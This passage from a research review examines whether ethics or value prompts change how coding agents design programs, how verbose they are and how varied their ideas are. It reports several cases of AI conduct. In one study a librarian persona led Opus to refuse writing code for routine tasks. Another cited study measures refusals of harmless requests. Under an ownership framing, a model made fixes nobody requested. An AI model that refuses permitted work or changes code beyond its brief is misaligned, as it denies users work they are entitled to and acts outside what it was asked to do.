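The study has a reasonable defence against this objection. No statement mentions graph cuts or populations of packings, and the same 133 words had to cover both a fishing net and a game of Tetris. The agent had to work out what boldness meant in each case, and it did so well enough to change the final program. Liang and colleagues set out to test this, and the openness results show that general guidance can shape particular designs. They provide much weaker evidence about whether an agent would apply values it had not been told to consult.

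That gap matters most for ethics prompts. The experiment stipulates that values are relevant, which an ordinary instruction file doesn't do. If Schwartz's relevance condition holds for models as well as people, moral text could have a considerably smaller effect in ordinary work than transcendence had here.

The follow-up that gave the agent less freedom also fits this reading. Liang and colleagues repeated 2048 with a fast search engine that the agent couldn't rewrite, though it could still tune settings such as how far ahead to look and how to weigh different features of the board. The gap between the highest and lowest group averages fell from 1.81 standard deviations of individual scores with a fully editable program to 0.70 with the fixed engine. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.8 among six groups of ten runs, so there's no clear sign that values mattered with the engine fixed.

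The steering view predicts this, because the agent had fewer open choices. The wording view can explain it equally well, since an agent can't follow advice to try a different algorithm if it isn't allowed to change the algorithm.

The effect also depends on the model. On the fishing-net problem, the gap between openness and conservation was about 60,000 points with Opus. With Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, scores were much lower with both texts, but the gap was wider, at about 86,000 points (478,869 against 393,062). With the still cheaper Haiku, the gap disappeared. Haiku's programs barely improved over the 15 rounds, which suggests that an agent needs a certain level of skill before a preference for bold changes can help. Liang and colleagues didn't test transcendence on the cheaper models.

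### Letting the agent edit its values

In another follow-up on the fishing-net problem, the agent could revise its value statement in every round, while the fixed rules did not change. The differences between the texts shrank to about a third. The average openness score fell from 571,927 to 557,242, and the average conservation score rose from 511,544 to 536,851. Transcendence dropped by about 2%, which could be due to chance.

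Most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, more like working notes than a general outlook, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. Liang and colleagues conclude that humans still need to oversee the design of values, but the scores only partly support this. Self-editing weakened a helpful statement and repaired a harmful one, and the average score across the four statements was almost unchanged, about 0.3% lower than without self-editing. A developer who isn't sure whether a value statement is well chosen might find that a fair trade-off, at least as far as scores are concerned.

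Liang and colleagues also had a research agent write two new statements based on the AI literature. One is closer to an AI company's idea of good conduct than anything in the main experiment. It says the agent should "stay principled when the shortcut is available" and answer objections openly instead of refusing evasively. The rest is about testing and revising work. This statement brought no detectable gain on either task where they tried it. Its average was about 1% below the control on the fishing-net problem and 14% below on 2048 (p = 0.055), where the placebo did slightly worse still.

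### Rewriting values in ethical language

The last follow-up seems to be the most direct test of ethics-oriented wording. Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness and conservation statements in the style of three ethical theories and tested them on the fishing-net problem. The deontological, or duty-based, version turned each preference into a rule, such as that the agent "MUST take the bold transformation". The utilitarian version compared outcomes. The virtue version described a character, with "you are restless" for openness and "you are careful" for conservation.

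All three openness rewrites scored below the original but above the no-values control. The version with rules averaged 559,659 and the version with outcomes 561,063, both about 2% below the original (p = 0.024 and 0.023). The virtue version scored about 1% lower, which could easily be chance. None of the declines is significant after correcting for the three comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

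For conservation, the version with rules scored 478,644, about 6% below the original, while the outcome and virtue versions scored slightly above it. None of these differences was significant either. The openness rules also scored below their original, which counts against the explanation that the conservation rules did so badly because "MUST" simply makes the agent follow a value more strongly. If that were the reason, the openness rules should have scored above the original.

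*Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) argues that a coherent character guides an agent better than a list of rules, because a few principles can produce suitable behaviour in cases that no rule covers. On this view, the virtue version should have an advantage. It did come closest to the original for openness, and its average was higher than the rules version's for both values. This is at most a hint of such an advantage, and a line about being restless is far from the coherent set of principles that the paper describes.

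More importantly, the rewrites changed the form of the values but not their content. None of them was meant to add concern for other people. A restless character who likes taking things apart isn't notably virtuous, and a duty to prefer bold transformations isn't a moral duty in the ordinary sense. The follow-up therefore tests whether engineering advice works better when written as a preference, a rule, a calculation or a personality, so it can't show what happens when a developer asks an agent to be honest or kind.

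Every rewrite was also longer than its original. The openness statement grew from 133 words to about 175, so the study can't separate the effect of ethical framing from that of length. Length alone seems an unlikely cause on this task, because the 132-word placebo, which included 125 words about the weather, scored almost the same as the seven-word control, and two of the longer conservation texts did slightly better than the shorter original. But about 40 extra words of rules or character description could still distract the agent from the advice that had made the openness statement useful.

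## Length, wording and role-play as rival explanations

Some developers load far more than forty extra words by default. K-Dense, an organisation that writes instructions for AI agents, publishes 503 files that each describe a profession, such as neurologist or climate scientist. The median file has 2,549 words. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether these files improve a model's answers. The test is much more about length and professional detail than about ethics, which shares one of the files' ten standard sections with units and vocabulary.

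### What long prompts cost

In Kassis's main comparison, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 4,488 science questions under five system prompts. One was the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The others were the file for the matching profession, that file's opening sentence alone, a file for an unrelated profession, and a general guide to scientific rigour about as long as a typical file.

Accuracy averaged 0.6 percentage points lower with the matching file than with the one-sentence prompt. The 95% interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −1.5 to +0.2, so the files may have made no difference to accuracy. They did make the answers longer, with 1.5 to 2.3 times as many output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and each answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much.

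Part of that cost comes from reading a longer prompt. The unrelated file and the general guide raised costs by similar amounts, while the one-sentence role hardly raised them. An agent that writes more under a long ethics prompt may therefore be reacting to the prompt's length, regardless of the values the prompt expresses.

The files hurt performance more clearly on problems that required tools. Kassis gave agents 60 bioinformatics problems and ran each one three times per prompt. Agents with the bioinformatician file solved 46.7% of them, compared with 56.7% for agents with the one-sentence prompt. Most of the gap seems to come from agents running out of tokens or time. Each run stopped after 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes, and agents with the file hit a limit in 88 of 180 runs, compared with 61 of 180 without it. In the first set of runs, agents that finished within the limits solved about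 88% of their problems with either prompt.

A file can use up a budget like this because the harness resends the system prompt on every turn. A typical file is about 4,800 tokens, so over 40 turns it uses 192,000 tokens, nearly a third of the limit. A 135-word value statement, like those of Liang and colleagues, would use about 7,000 tokens, or a little over 1%. A short moral paragraph is therefore unlikely to crowd out work this way, though a company's full ethical code pasted into an instruction file might. Kassis works for K-Dense, which if anything makes a result unfavourable to the company's files more credible.

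Another of Kassis's results shows how easily the effect of a longer prompt can be mistaken for the effect of professional advice. On one set of questions, nearly 28% of first attempts with the one-sentence prompt failed at the provider and returned no answer, against about 1% with the long prompts. If those failures count as wrong answers, the matching file beats the one-sentence prompt by 17.6 points. But the two controls, the unrelated file and the general guide, did just as well.

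Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy, which complicates the choice of a placebo. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models read thousands of words of solutions to unrelated problems before solving a new one. Their accuracy fell by 16 percentage points compared with a fresh attempt, and more than half of their wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The placebo used by Liang and colleagues was short and contained nothing to copy, and it barely changed their pooled scores (delta = −0.06).

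Instructions about length can also change an agent's work. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final responses under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line four days after adding it.

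The line limited the agent's remarks and didn't mention its code, so the drop counts as spillover as defined here. It likely happened because the agent works things out in those remarks. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it "smarter on hard problems". The drop is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the wording view, on which qualities the prompt doesn't list stay the same. An ethics prompt could accidentally do similar harm, for instance by telling the agent that a considerate colleague doesn't waste people's time.

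A moral paragraph's effect on an agent's verbosity also depends on the harness's existing instructions about length. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent limits each turn to one block of thought and one command, while OpenHands, another coding agent, leaves length mostly to the model. The same paragraph can therefore increase verbosity more in OpenHands.

Longer output can even create a spurious effect. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tests a common measure of how alike texts are on Reddit comments. By this measure, comments from right-leaning users seemed to have grown more alike than those from left-leaning users. The researchers then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, so only the approximate lengths were preserved. The replacements still reproduced 81% of the gap. A measure of how alike programs are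 could fail in the same way, so an experimenter should run this check before concluding that an ethics prompt made an agent's designs more uniform.

### Naming what the grader rewards

Even a short prompt can raise a score by naming the qualities that the grader looks for. Santiago's *LLM Preamble* tests this idea in detail. None of its prompts is ethics-oriented, and the models wrote each program in a single reply, without tools.

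In the first round, seven models wrote programs under several system prompts, and Santiago scored 274 of the programs. According to *v1 vs v2*, which compares the project's two rounds, 65% of the score came from automatic analysis of the code's structure and 35% from language models' ratings of the comments and of idiom, meaning how natural the code looks to an experienced Python programmer. The system prompts made no detectable difference to this combined score (p = 0.633). With the ratings alone, p would have been 0.003.

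Santiago concluded that the formula had hidden a real effect, and based the second round's score entirely on language models' ratings. Idiom and comments counted for 45% each, and a list of 11 possible faults made up the remaining 10%. *Worked Example* reports that ten models each wrote two programs for each of seven tasks under each of nine prompts, 1,260 programs in total. Ten models then judged the programs without knowing which prompt had produced them. This time, the differences between prompts were far too large to be chance.

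Programs written with no system prompt averaged 0.778 out of 1. After adjustment for model and task, a directive with 12 numbered demands, including idiomatic code and documented interfaces, raised the score by 0.046. The "junior developer" prompt lowered it by 0.060. A production prompt of about 3,000 tokens raised it by 0.024, which could be due to chance. *LLM Preamble Experiments*, the project's overview, calls the effects modest, at about 3 to 6 points out of 100.

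The successful directive, which *Preambles* reproduces in full, also tells the model to write for a maintainer who doesn't know the code. An ethics prompt could easily include the same line as an example of consideration for others. If the agent then wrote better documentation, the improvement would come from that wording, though it would look like an effect of kindness.

To find out why the directive worked, Santiago tested three more prompts on one task, which was to write a program that reads mathematical expressions. Each prompt was used for ten programs. *Confound probes* reports that an expert-sounding directive about compactness and efficiency lowered the score by 0.155, and one that told the model to omit most type hints and leave unusual inputs to the caller lowered it by 0.154. A plain list of the judges' criteria raised the score by 0.015, compared with 0.021 for the full directive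 on the same task. Santiago therefore attributes about 70% of the directive's benefit to naming the criteria.

That 70% deserves little weight because it is one small difference divided by another, and the plain list's gain could easily be chance (p = 0.50). As a check, Santiago ran ten more programs with no system prompt, and they averaged 0.806, compared with 0.827 in the main run. The two batches with no prompt therefore differed by 0.021, the same as the full directive's apparent benefit. The two large drops are much more reliable because they are about seven times that size.

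It also isn't clear how deep the changes went. In the second round, eight of nine automatic measures of the code again showed no clear difference between prompts (*Finding 5 — Static-analysis tools cannot detect preamble effects on craft*). Santiago attributes this to the measures, which may miss good craft. But the prompts may have mainly changed what a reader notices first, such as comments and type hints. The judges' ratings suggest this, since their scores for algorithms and data structures did not differ detectably between prompts. No human rated any of the code (*Limitations*).

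*LLM Preamble* found no effect on design choices, and the effects it found on documentation look mostly like models following instructions. But a single reply may be too short to test design. In the study by Liang and colleagues, agents had 15 rounds in which to replace an algorithm, and some value statements clearly affected whether they did.

Naming a quality in a prompt doesn't guarantee an improvement in it, either. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested prompts that describe experts, and Santiago's *Related Work* reports that overall accuracy fell from about 71.6% to 68%. One of the personas includes the sentence "Accuracy is your highest value". The overall average doesn't show how that persona performed, but the sentence casts doubt on Santiago's suggestion that such personas never mentioned accuracy.

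The closest parallel to a test of ethical language is probably *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), which tests a coding prompt based on Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must risk being refuted. On a very small code model, structured prompts raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts by 20 to 22 percentage points. But a version reduced to its labels did as well as the full Popperian prompt, whose advantage over a placebo was not statistically significant. The gain came from giving the model a structure to work through. A much stronger model might benefit more from the philosophy itself, but a test of an ethics prompt with headings and numbered steps still needs a placebo with the same format.

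### Playing the part

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* offers strong evidence that a model can take on habits its system prompt doesn't state. Its researchers gave 12 short coding tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using four system prompts and running each combination five times, which produced 480 answers. One prompt was neutral. The others told the life stories of Maya, an engineer who likes structure; Ron, a start-up engineer who is sceptical of abstraction; and Linnea, a research librarian. In the table, correctness is the share of test cases passed, and length is the number of visible characters in each answer.

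| Persona | Opus length | Opus correctness | GPT-5.5 length | GPT-5.5 correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,472 | 0.92 | 1,569 | 0.97 |
| Maya | +16% | 0.87 | −3% | 0.96 |
| Ron | −30% | 0.90 | −25% | 0.96 |
| Linnea | −20% | 0.67 | −9% | 0.95 |

Ron's shorter answers are weak evidence of role-play. His life story mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', so both models may have followed a hint about length.

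Nothing in Linnea's story concerns code, length or turning work down. Even so, 55 of Opus's 60 answers as Linnea contained a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 had no code. In one of those 12, Opus offered to find the user three books and a database tutorial on data structures. GPT-5.5 never added a disclaimer or left out the code, and its correctness barely changed.

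The 12 answers without code explain most of Opus's fall in correctness, because each scored zero. If they had matched the no-persona average, Opus would have scored about 0.86 as Linnea instead of 0.67. All 12 came from three tasks that asked for a program from scratch. Opus always supplied code when asked to repair or reorganise an existing program. So the persona seems to have affected whether Opus wrote code more than how well it wrote it. Prompt length can't easily explain this, because Linnea's story was about as long as the engineers'.

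The researchers registered some tests before collecting data, including those of output length and of whether the two models react differently to personas. Both gave positive results, though they later switched their main measure of length from tokens to characters. The researchers defined and counted disclaimers and refusals only after seeing them in the answers, so the finding about them still needs a replication planned in advance.

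The difference between the models is also less certain for correctness than for length. When the researchers treated the 12 tasks, rather than the individual answers, as independent observations, the difference in correctness was no longer significant (p = 0.116), but the difference in visible length remained strong. The study could hardly have found a benefit from any persona, because both models already passed more than 90% of the test cases without one.

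For Opus, the librarian result favours the shared-character view, because Linnea's story contains no instruction to refuse. But ethics prompts rarely give an agent an identity that conflicts with programming. A programmer can be kind, so describing the agent as kind gives the model much less reason to turn down the job.

Roles that fit the job can still change design. Willison (2026), in *198 posts tagged “prompt-engineering”*, quotes Anthropic's guidance for Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests on small coding tasks, the model tended to add to the existing structure, even if that duplicated code, when the prompt presented the code base as someone else's or didn't mention ownership. When the prompt said the code belonged to the model, it often merged the duplicates and sometimes made related fixes that nobody had requested. Merging duplicates is close to obedience to the prompt, since an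 owner has an obvious reason to do it, but the unrequested fixes look more like spillover. An ethics prompt that tells an agent to take responsibility for its work might well have a similar effect, though the guidance reports no test of one.

Models also react to descriptions of the user. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, added a sentence or so about the developer's nationality, gender and experience to purely technical problems. Across 18 such descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, all 18 raised correctness, by 3.4% to 5.7%. Effects on style and maintainability were negligible (delta below 0.15). Because every description helped GPT-OSS-120B, the added context is a likelier cause than the particular person described. So even a harmless biography isn't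 a neutral placebo in an experiment, and a result from one model may be reversed on another.

### A test that would separate them

None of these experiments varied moral content while holding length and engineering advice fixed. A direct test could do this with two blocks of prompt text, each about 70 words long. The moral block would state that strangers matter as much as people one knows, that honesty matters more than getting credit, and that the agent should be kind. The engineering block would contain advice to prefer one general rule to many special cases, try a new algorithm before tuning the old one, and keep the program readable. Each block would be matched with a neutral text of the same length and layout, on a topic such as seabirds. The moral block should contain no threats or other pressure, because these may have separate effects on behaviour.

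Combining the blocks gives four system prompts of equal length: moral and engineering, moral and neutral, neutral and engineering, and two neutral blocks, which is the placebo. A fifth group of runs would have no added text, to show the effect of length alone.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) is a precedent for varying content and length separately. The study presented two kinds of numerical information, each in a standard and a compact form, and compared a model's responses to each pair of prompts. Differences in the responses correlated with differences in content (rank correlation of +0.41) and hardly at all with differences in length (−0.09). These correlations are rough because there were only six pairs, but the design avoids the usual problem that richer text is also longer.

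The tasks should leave the design open, as the fishing-net problem does, and have no moral content. The agent's instruction file shouldn't tell it to consult its values, because ordinary instruction files don't. Hidden test cases would provide the held-out score, and graders who don't know which prompt each run used would sort the programs by algorithm. The graders should see the code without comments or chat, because under the Maya and Ron prompts Opus sometimes slipped into character with phrases like "in my experience", which would reveal the prompt. Comments and verbosity would need separate measures.

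If length is the cause, all four texts should change the programs by about the same amount compared with no text. If wording is the cause, the engineering block should change them and the moral block shouldn't. If the moral block changed the programs both with and without the engineering block, that would count against both explanations. The kind of change would then help distinguish the steering view from the shared-character view. A second experiment could test whether role-play strengthens the effect by presenting the same values as a list of principles and as the life story of someone who holds them.

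In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code models information about errors in their failed programs, and credited its content only if the models did better with it than with either no help or a placebo of the same form. The models passed the visible tests on 10 of 40 hard problems with the real information and 12 with the placebo, so the content did not meet that standard. In a test of spillover, results with the moral text would have to differ from those with no text and those with a placebo, in either direction, since the moral text could make results worse.

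### How many runs it would take

The number of runs depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to find. Let d be the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. With ten runs per group, d² must be at least 1.57, so d must be about 1.25. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, Cliff's delta is 2Φ(d/√2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

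| Runs per group | Smallest d with 80% power | Equivalent Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Liang and colleagues ran each text ten times on each of six tasks, for 60 runs per text. On a single task, they would usually have missed an effect with a delta below about 0.6. The pooled delta for transcendence was −0.16, and a study would need about 190 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Their experiment therefore can't rule out a modest effect of moral content, whether helpful or harmful.

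Crossing the two blocks halves the number of runs needed per prompt, to about 7.85/d², because the experimenter estimates the effect of the moral block by comparing the two prompts that contain it with the two that don't. For d = 0.5, that is 32 runs per prompt and 128 in all. At about $28 each, roughly what Liang and colleagues paid, they would cost around $3,600, plus the cost of the runs with no added text. Testing whether the engineering advice changes the effect of the moral block takes four times as many runs for a difference of the same size, because it means comparing one difference with another. Planning three outcomes, with a stricter threshold to account for them, raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 21.

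Verbosity may take the most runs to measure. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of eight leading models in which token use on the same task varied up to 30-fold between runs. An experimenter should compare logarithms of token counts so that a few enormous runs don't dominate the average. If one standard deviation on this scale is a doubling, a moral paragraph that made the agent use 20% more tokens would have a d of only about 0.26, and a simple comparison with the placebo would need about 230 runs in each group.

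## Creativity and the range of ideas an agent tries

Counting an agent's ideas requires judging whether two attempts are different ideas or versions of the same one. Suppose an agent tries to speed up a slow route planner by enlarging its cache, then by enlarging it again, then by replacing the search algorithm. Most programmers would say these three attempts represent two ideas.

### Novelty and usefulness

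Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, measured how much each attempt differs from the agent's own earlier attempts and from published human solutions, and how well it works. They used ten past machine-learning contests from Kaggle, each with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions for comparison. A language model rated novelty from 0, for a routine change such as a new learning rate, to 4, for a transformed approach. For novelty within a run, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.73.

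They put usefulness on a scale set by human results:

impact = (agent's score − sample entry's score) / (best human score − sample entry's score)

An attempt that matches the contest's sample entry has an impact of 0, and one that matches the best human has an impact of 1.

Agents running GPT-5, a model from 2025, averaged 1.42 for novelty relative to the human solutions, while solutions by gold medallists averaged 0.74. Yet only 21% of the GPT-5 runs did well enough for a medal. In one run, on recognising diseases in cassava leaves, the agent reached a highly unusual method by its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row. As a check, Bhushan and colleagues also rated programs written for a different contest. These averaged 2.39, which shows that a program can score high for novelty even if it solves the wrong problem.

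*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies correctness by novelty, so a wrong program scores zero however novel it is. Larger models in the paper's tests were more correct but strayed less from a baseline solution. If an ethics prompt had the same two effects, they might cancel out in the combined score, so an experimenter should also report correctness and novelty separately.

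The distance between ideas is also hard to measure. Researchers often turn each idea into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) shows that wording can distort the scores. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope had 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. An ethics prompt that gave all of an agent's comments the same considerate tone could similarly make different algorithms look alike.

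Researchers haven't settled whether a wider range of ideas leads to better programs. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites earlier work in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-Bench, the collection Bhushan and colleagues drew their contests from. But Bhushan and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03 to +0.06) between the change in an agent's novelty from one attempt to the next and the change in its score. Both findings could be right, since a broad search can improve the final result of a run even if most of the unusual attempts fail.

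### Ambition and restraint in vendors' prompts

Companies already put instructions about creativity in their agents' prompts, but as engineering guidance rather than ethics. nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* compares the wording from early 2026. OpenAI told Codex to "feel free to be ambitious and demonstrate creativity with your implementation" in new projects, but to do exactly what the user asked, with "surgical precision", in existing code. Anthropic mostly asked Claude Code for restraint. The agent was told not to add unrequested features or build helper functions for one-time jobs, because "three similar lines of code is better than a premature abstraction."

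The prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialised for coding, omitted the passages on ambition and autonomy, and nilenso suspects that OpenAI trained the behaviour into the model instead. An agent may therefore be ambitious even without such text in its prompt.

In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig describes two agents that both ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code's harness on a subset of repair tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. One had Claude Code's own system prompt and the other had Codex's. Their approaches diverged almost at once. With the Codex prompt, the agent read the documentation, worked out the whole problem and then wrote the fix once. With the Claude prompt, it tried something, saw what broke and repaired it. Both agents solved every task in the subset.

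So the prompt changed the order of work, but the swap is weak evidence about creativity. Repairing a known bug leaves little room for different designs, and a task that both agents always solve can't show which prompt is better. Breunig doesn't report the number of tasks. The Codex prompt was also more than twice as long as Claude Code's, so length could have contributed to the change, and nobody tested a placebo prompt.

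A prompt written for one model can also work badly on another. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Branwen describes a user who complained that Claude couldn't do even simple copyediting. The user had pasted in an old ChatGPT system prompt that made Claude say almost nothing.

### Why Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives "overconstraining" as the reason. Firm rules had protected users from older models' worst mistakes, but they were wrong for some requests. For example, the old prompt told the agent to "default to writing no comments", even though very complex code may need them. The new prompt tells it to match the comments, naming and idiom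 of the surrounding code.

Anthropic also dropped examples of how to use tools after finding that the examples confined the models to "a certain exploration space". Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team put it more strongly in Willison's interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), saying the model "was just more creative than the examples we gave it."

Other experiments give this some support. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 invent products for college students, and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. Adding examples of good ideas lowered diversity from 0.585 to 0.572. This drop is small, and GPT-4, a 2023 model, is very different from Fable 5.

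Anthropic's evidence for its explanation is thin. The company reports "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, which suggests that most of the old prompt was unnecessary but doesn't show that designs became more varied. In the interview with Willison, Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, said these evaluations mainly check whether Claude makes the right decisions, fixes the bug and passes the tests. The cut removed examples, prohibitions and repeated instructions together, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them mattered. Anthropic still gives older models the full prompt.

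Shihipar's remarks on prohibitions probably matter most for ethics prompts. Shihipar says that "do not do this" is a very strong impulse for Claude, and that it becomes confusing when a user later asks for something that conflicts with it. An ethics prompt written as a list of bans could therefore restrict an agent in situations its author never considered, while a paragraph describing what to care about might not.

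### How training narrows variety

The evidence that training narrows what models produce is much better. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers and measured how different the answers were in meaning. The base model had only learned to predict text. After further training on example answers, on preferences between answers and on rewards for correct ones, a version that reasons step by step kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and one that answers directly kept 34%. Versions given only the reward training kept 93% but were much less accurate.

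Part of this loss is welcome, because some of the variety came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained. On two tests of writing short programs, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the variety lost there was in wrong code. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) summarises a study of open-ended programming with a similar result. Models trained on preferences varied less in wording and syntax but produced a greater variety of working programs, mainly because more of their programs worked.

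Even so, trying a narrower range of solutions can hurt performance on code. On one programming test, the reasoning version of Olmo solved 87.7% of problems on the first try, compared with 81.2% for the version that answers directly. With 16 tries, the reasoning version solved fewer, 95.7% compared with 98.2%. Karouzos and colleagues explain that its extra tries mostly repeated the same solution. An agent that gets stuck and starts over could also repeat itself in this way.

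The loss of diversity during training doesn't show that teaching a model good values makes it less inventive, and even if it did, an ethics prompt wouldn't necessarily have the same effect. The reasoning version lost 62% of its diversity in a single stage, when it was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the size of that loss to having so few teacher models, which has nothing to do with moral values.

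A prompt also differs from training because it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A coding agent has already been trained when it reads an instruction file, so the variety that training removed is missing with or without the moral paragraph. Measuring the paragraph's effect requires comparing the same trained model with and without it, and studies of training don't make that comparison.

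Still, text alone can narrow a model's output. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models to complete metaphors such as "time is ...". With a plain prompt, the answers ranged from rubber bands to worms. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, one model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. The friendly opening acted as a cue about character and brought out the habits of an AI assistant, much as the shared-character view would predict. But a coding agent is already in that role, so an ethics prompt can't cause the same switch again. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a moral cue would narrow an assistant's ideas any further.

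### What prompts do to the range of ideas

Liang and colleagues' transcendence statement, which mixed moral and technical advice, seems to be the only moral or safety prompt with a published test of its effect on idea generation or software design. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) called the relationship between creativity and alignment with other values "underexplored", which is still true of prompts.

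Researchers have tested personas mostly on generating ideas for consumer products. Terwiesch and colleagues raised the diversity of GPT-4o's ideas by giving different sessions different random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. When they instead had the model make each idea "bolder", diversity fell. This seems to conflict with the openness statement's result, which was a wider search by coding agents. But those agents had specific advice about trying new algorithms, and a score that showed which ones worked.

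Personas don't always make ideas more varied, either. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which GPT-4 suggested unmet needs that a business built on reuse might serve. Its suggestions were more alike with random personas (average similarity 0.56) than with no persona (0.465).

Deng and colleagues suggest when a persona should widen the range of ideas. They had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products per session, one at a time. Personas of ordinary people made sessions differ more from each other, because each persona gave the model a different starting point. But the ideas within a session became more alike, because the persona stayed in the context and influenced all of them. The best results came from combining personas with a procedure in which the model lists short titles, revises them to be more different, and then writes out the full ideas. This combination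 produced more diverse ideas than people did.

An ethics prompt is closer to one persona used in every session. If the finding carries over to code, a fixed moral character would add no variety between runs and might make an agent more repetitive within a run. But the same would be true of any fixed character.

### Caution and neglected users

Moral caution might make an agent try a narrower range of ideas. This could lead to worse work, because bad ideas are easy to discard and the result depends on the best idea rather than the average one.

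The evidence that moral text has this effect is weak. On the fishing-net problem, only the conservation agents kept entirely to the simpler design, and their instructions recommended proven methods. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a moral system prompt based on four "contemplative" axioms and found that it only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, while a tax-evader persona increased them sharply. Refusals are a crude measure, however, because an agent can accept a job and still choose an unimaginative design.

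Restrictions can also widen a search. Wang and colleagues wanted models to find new algorithms, so they banned the programming techniques a model had used in its last solution and asked for another. Terwiesch and colleagues increased diversity with arbitrary requirements, such as that a product "must fold flat to fit in an envelope". A restriction seems to widen the search when it rules out the usual answer and narrow it when it favors that answer. "Never send users' photos off the device" rules out the usual photo search, which runs on a server, so the agent has to design something else. "People depend on you, so stay with what is known to work" steers the agent toward the usual design.

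The more hopeful claim is that concern for neglected users leads to new designs. Terwiesch and colleagues treat an idea as a match between a need and a solution, so a new need should open up new solutions. This fits one of their most successful methods, in which they gave GPT-4o 100 ideas from students and had it solve the same problems in other ways. That brought the diversity of its ideas close to the human level.

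But people had found those needs, and each was specific. "Care about those whom others overlook" doesn't specify anyone, so the agent would have to work out who they are. On a booking page for a clinic, it might think of patients without smartphones and add booking by text message. That would be a new design, though a reviewer could fairly say the agent was just obeying the prompt. Circle packing involves no overlooked people, so the claim gives no reason to expect a better algorithm there.

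It also isn't clear that the concern has to be moral. A developer could give two agents the same list of overlooked patients, describing them to one agent as people it has a duty to serve and presenting the list to the other as market research. If both agents suggested booking by text message equally often, the list would explain the idea better than the moral framing would.

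## Risk-taking, thoroughness and deference

An ethics prompt could change how carefully an agent checks its ideas, or how readily it defers when a file or a user is wrong, without changing the ideas themselves. Researchers have studied carefulness mostly through emotional framing, text that expresses trust in the agent, threatens it or appeals to its pride. Emotional framing is different from moral instruction, but one sentence can easily do both. For example, "People depend on you" gives the agent a moral reason and puts it under some pressure.

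### Trust and fear in debugging

Some developers use prompts that threaten their coding agents. One collection of these prompts, with over 13,000 stars on GitHub, includes the warning that a better model will replace an agent that fails. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compares this approach with NoPUA, a system prompt that expresses trust in the agent's ability and judgment. WUJI also designed NoPUA, and so had a stake in the result.

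In the first of two studies, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, fixed six real bugs and reviewed three modules from one code base of about 3,000 lines. The agent did each task once with NoPUA and once with only the task description. WUJI counted "hidden" issues, which the task description hadn't mentioned. The agent found 51 with NoPUA and 32 without it, and took 42 investigative steps instead of 23.

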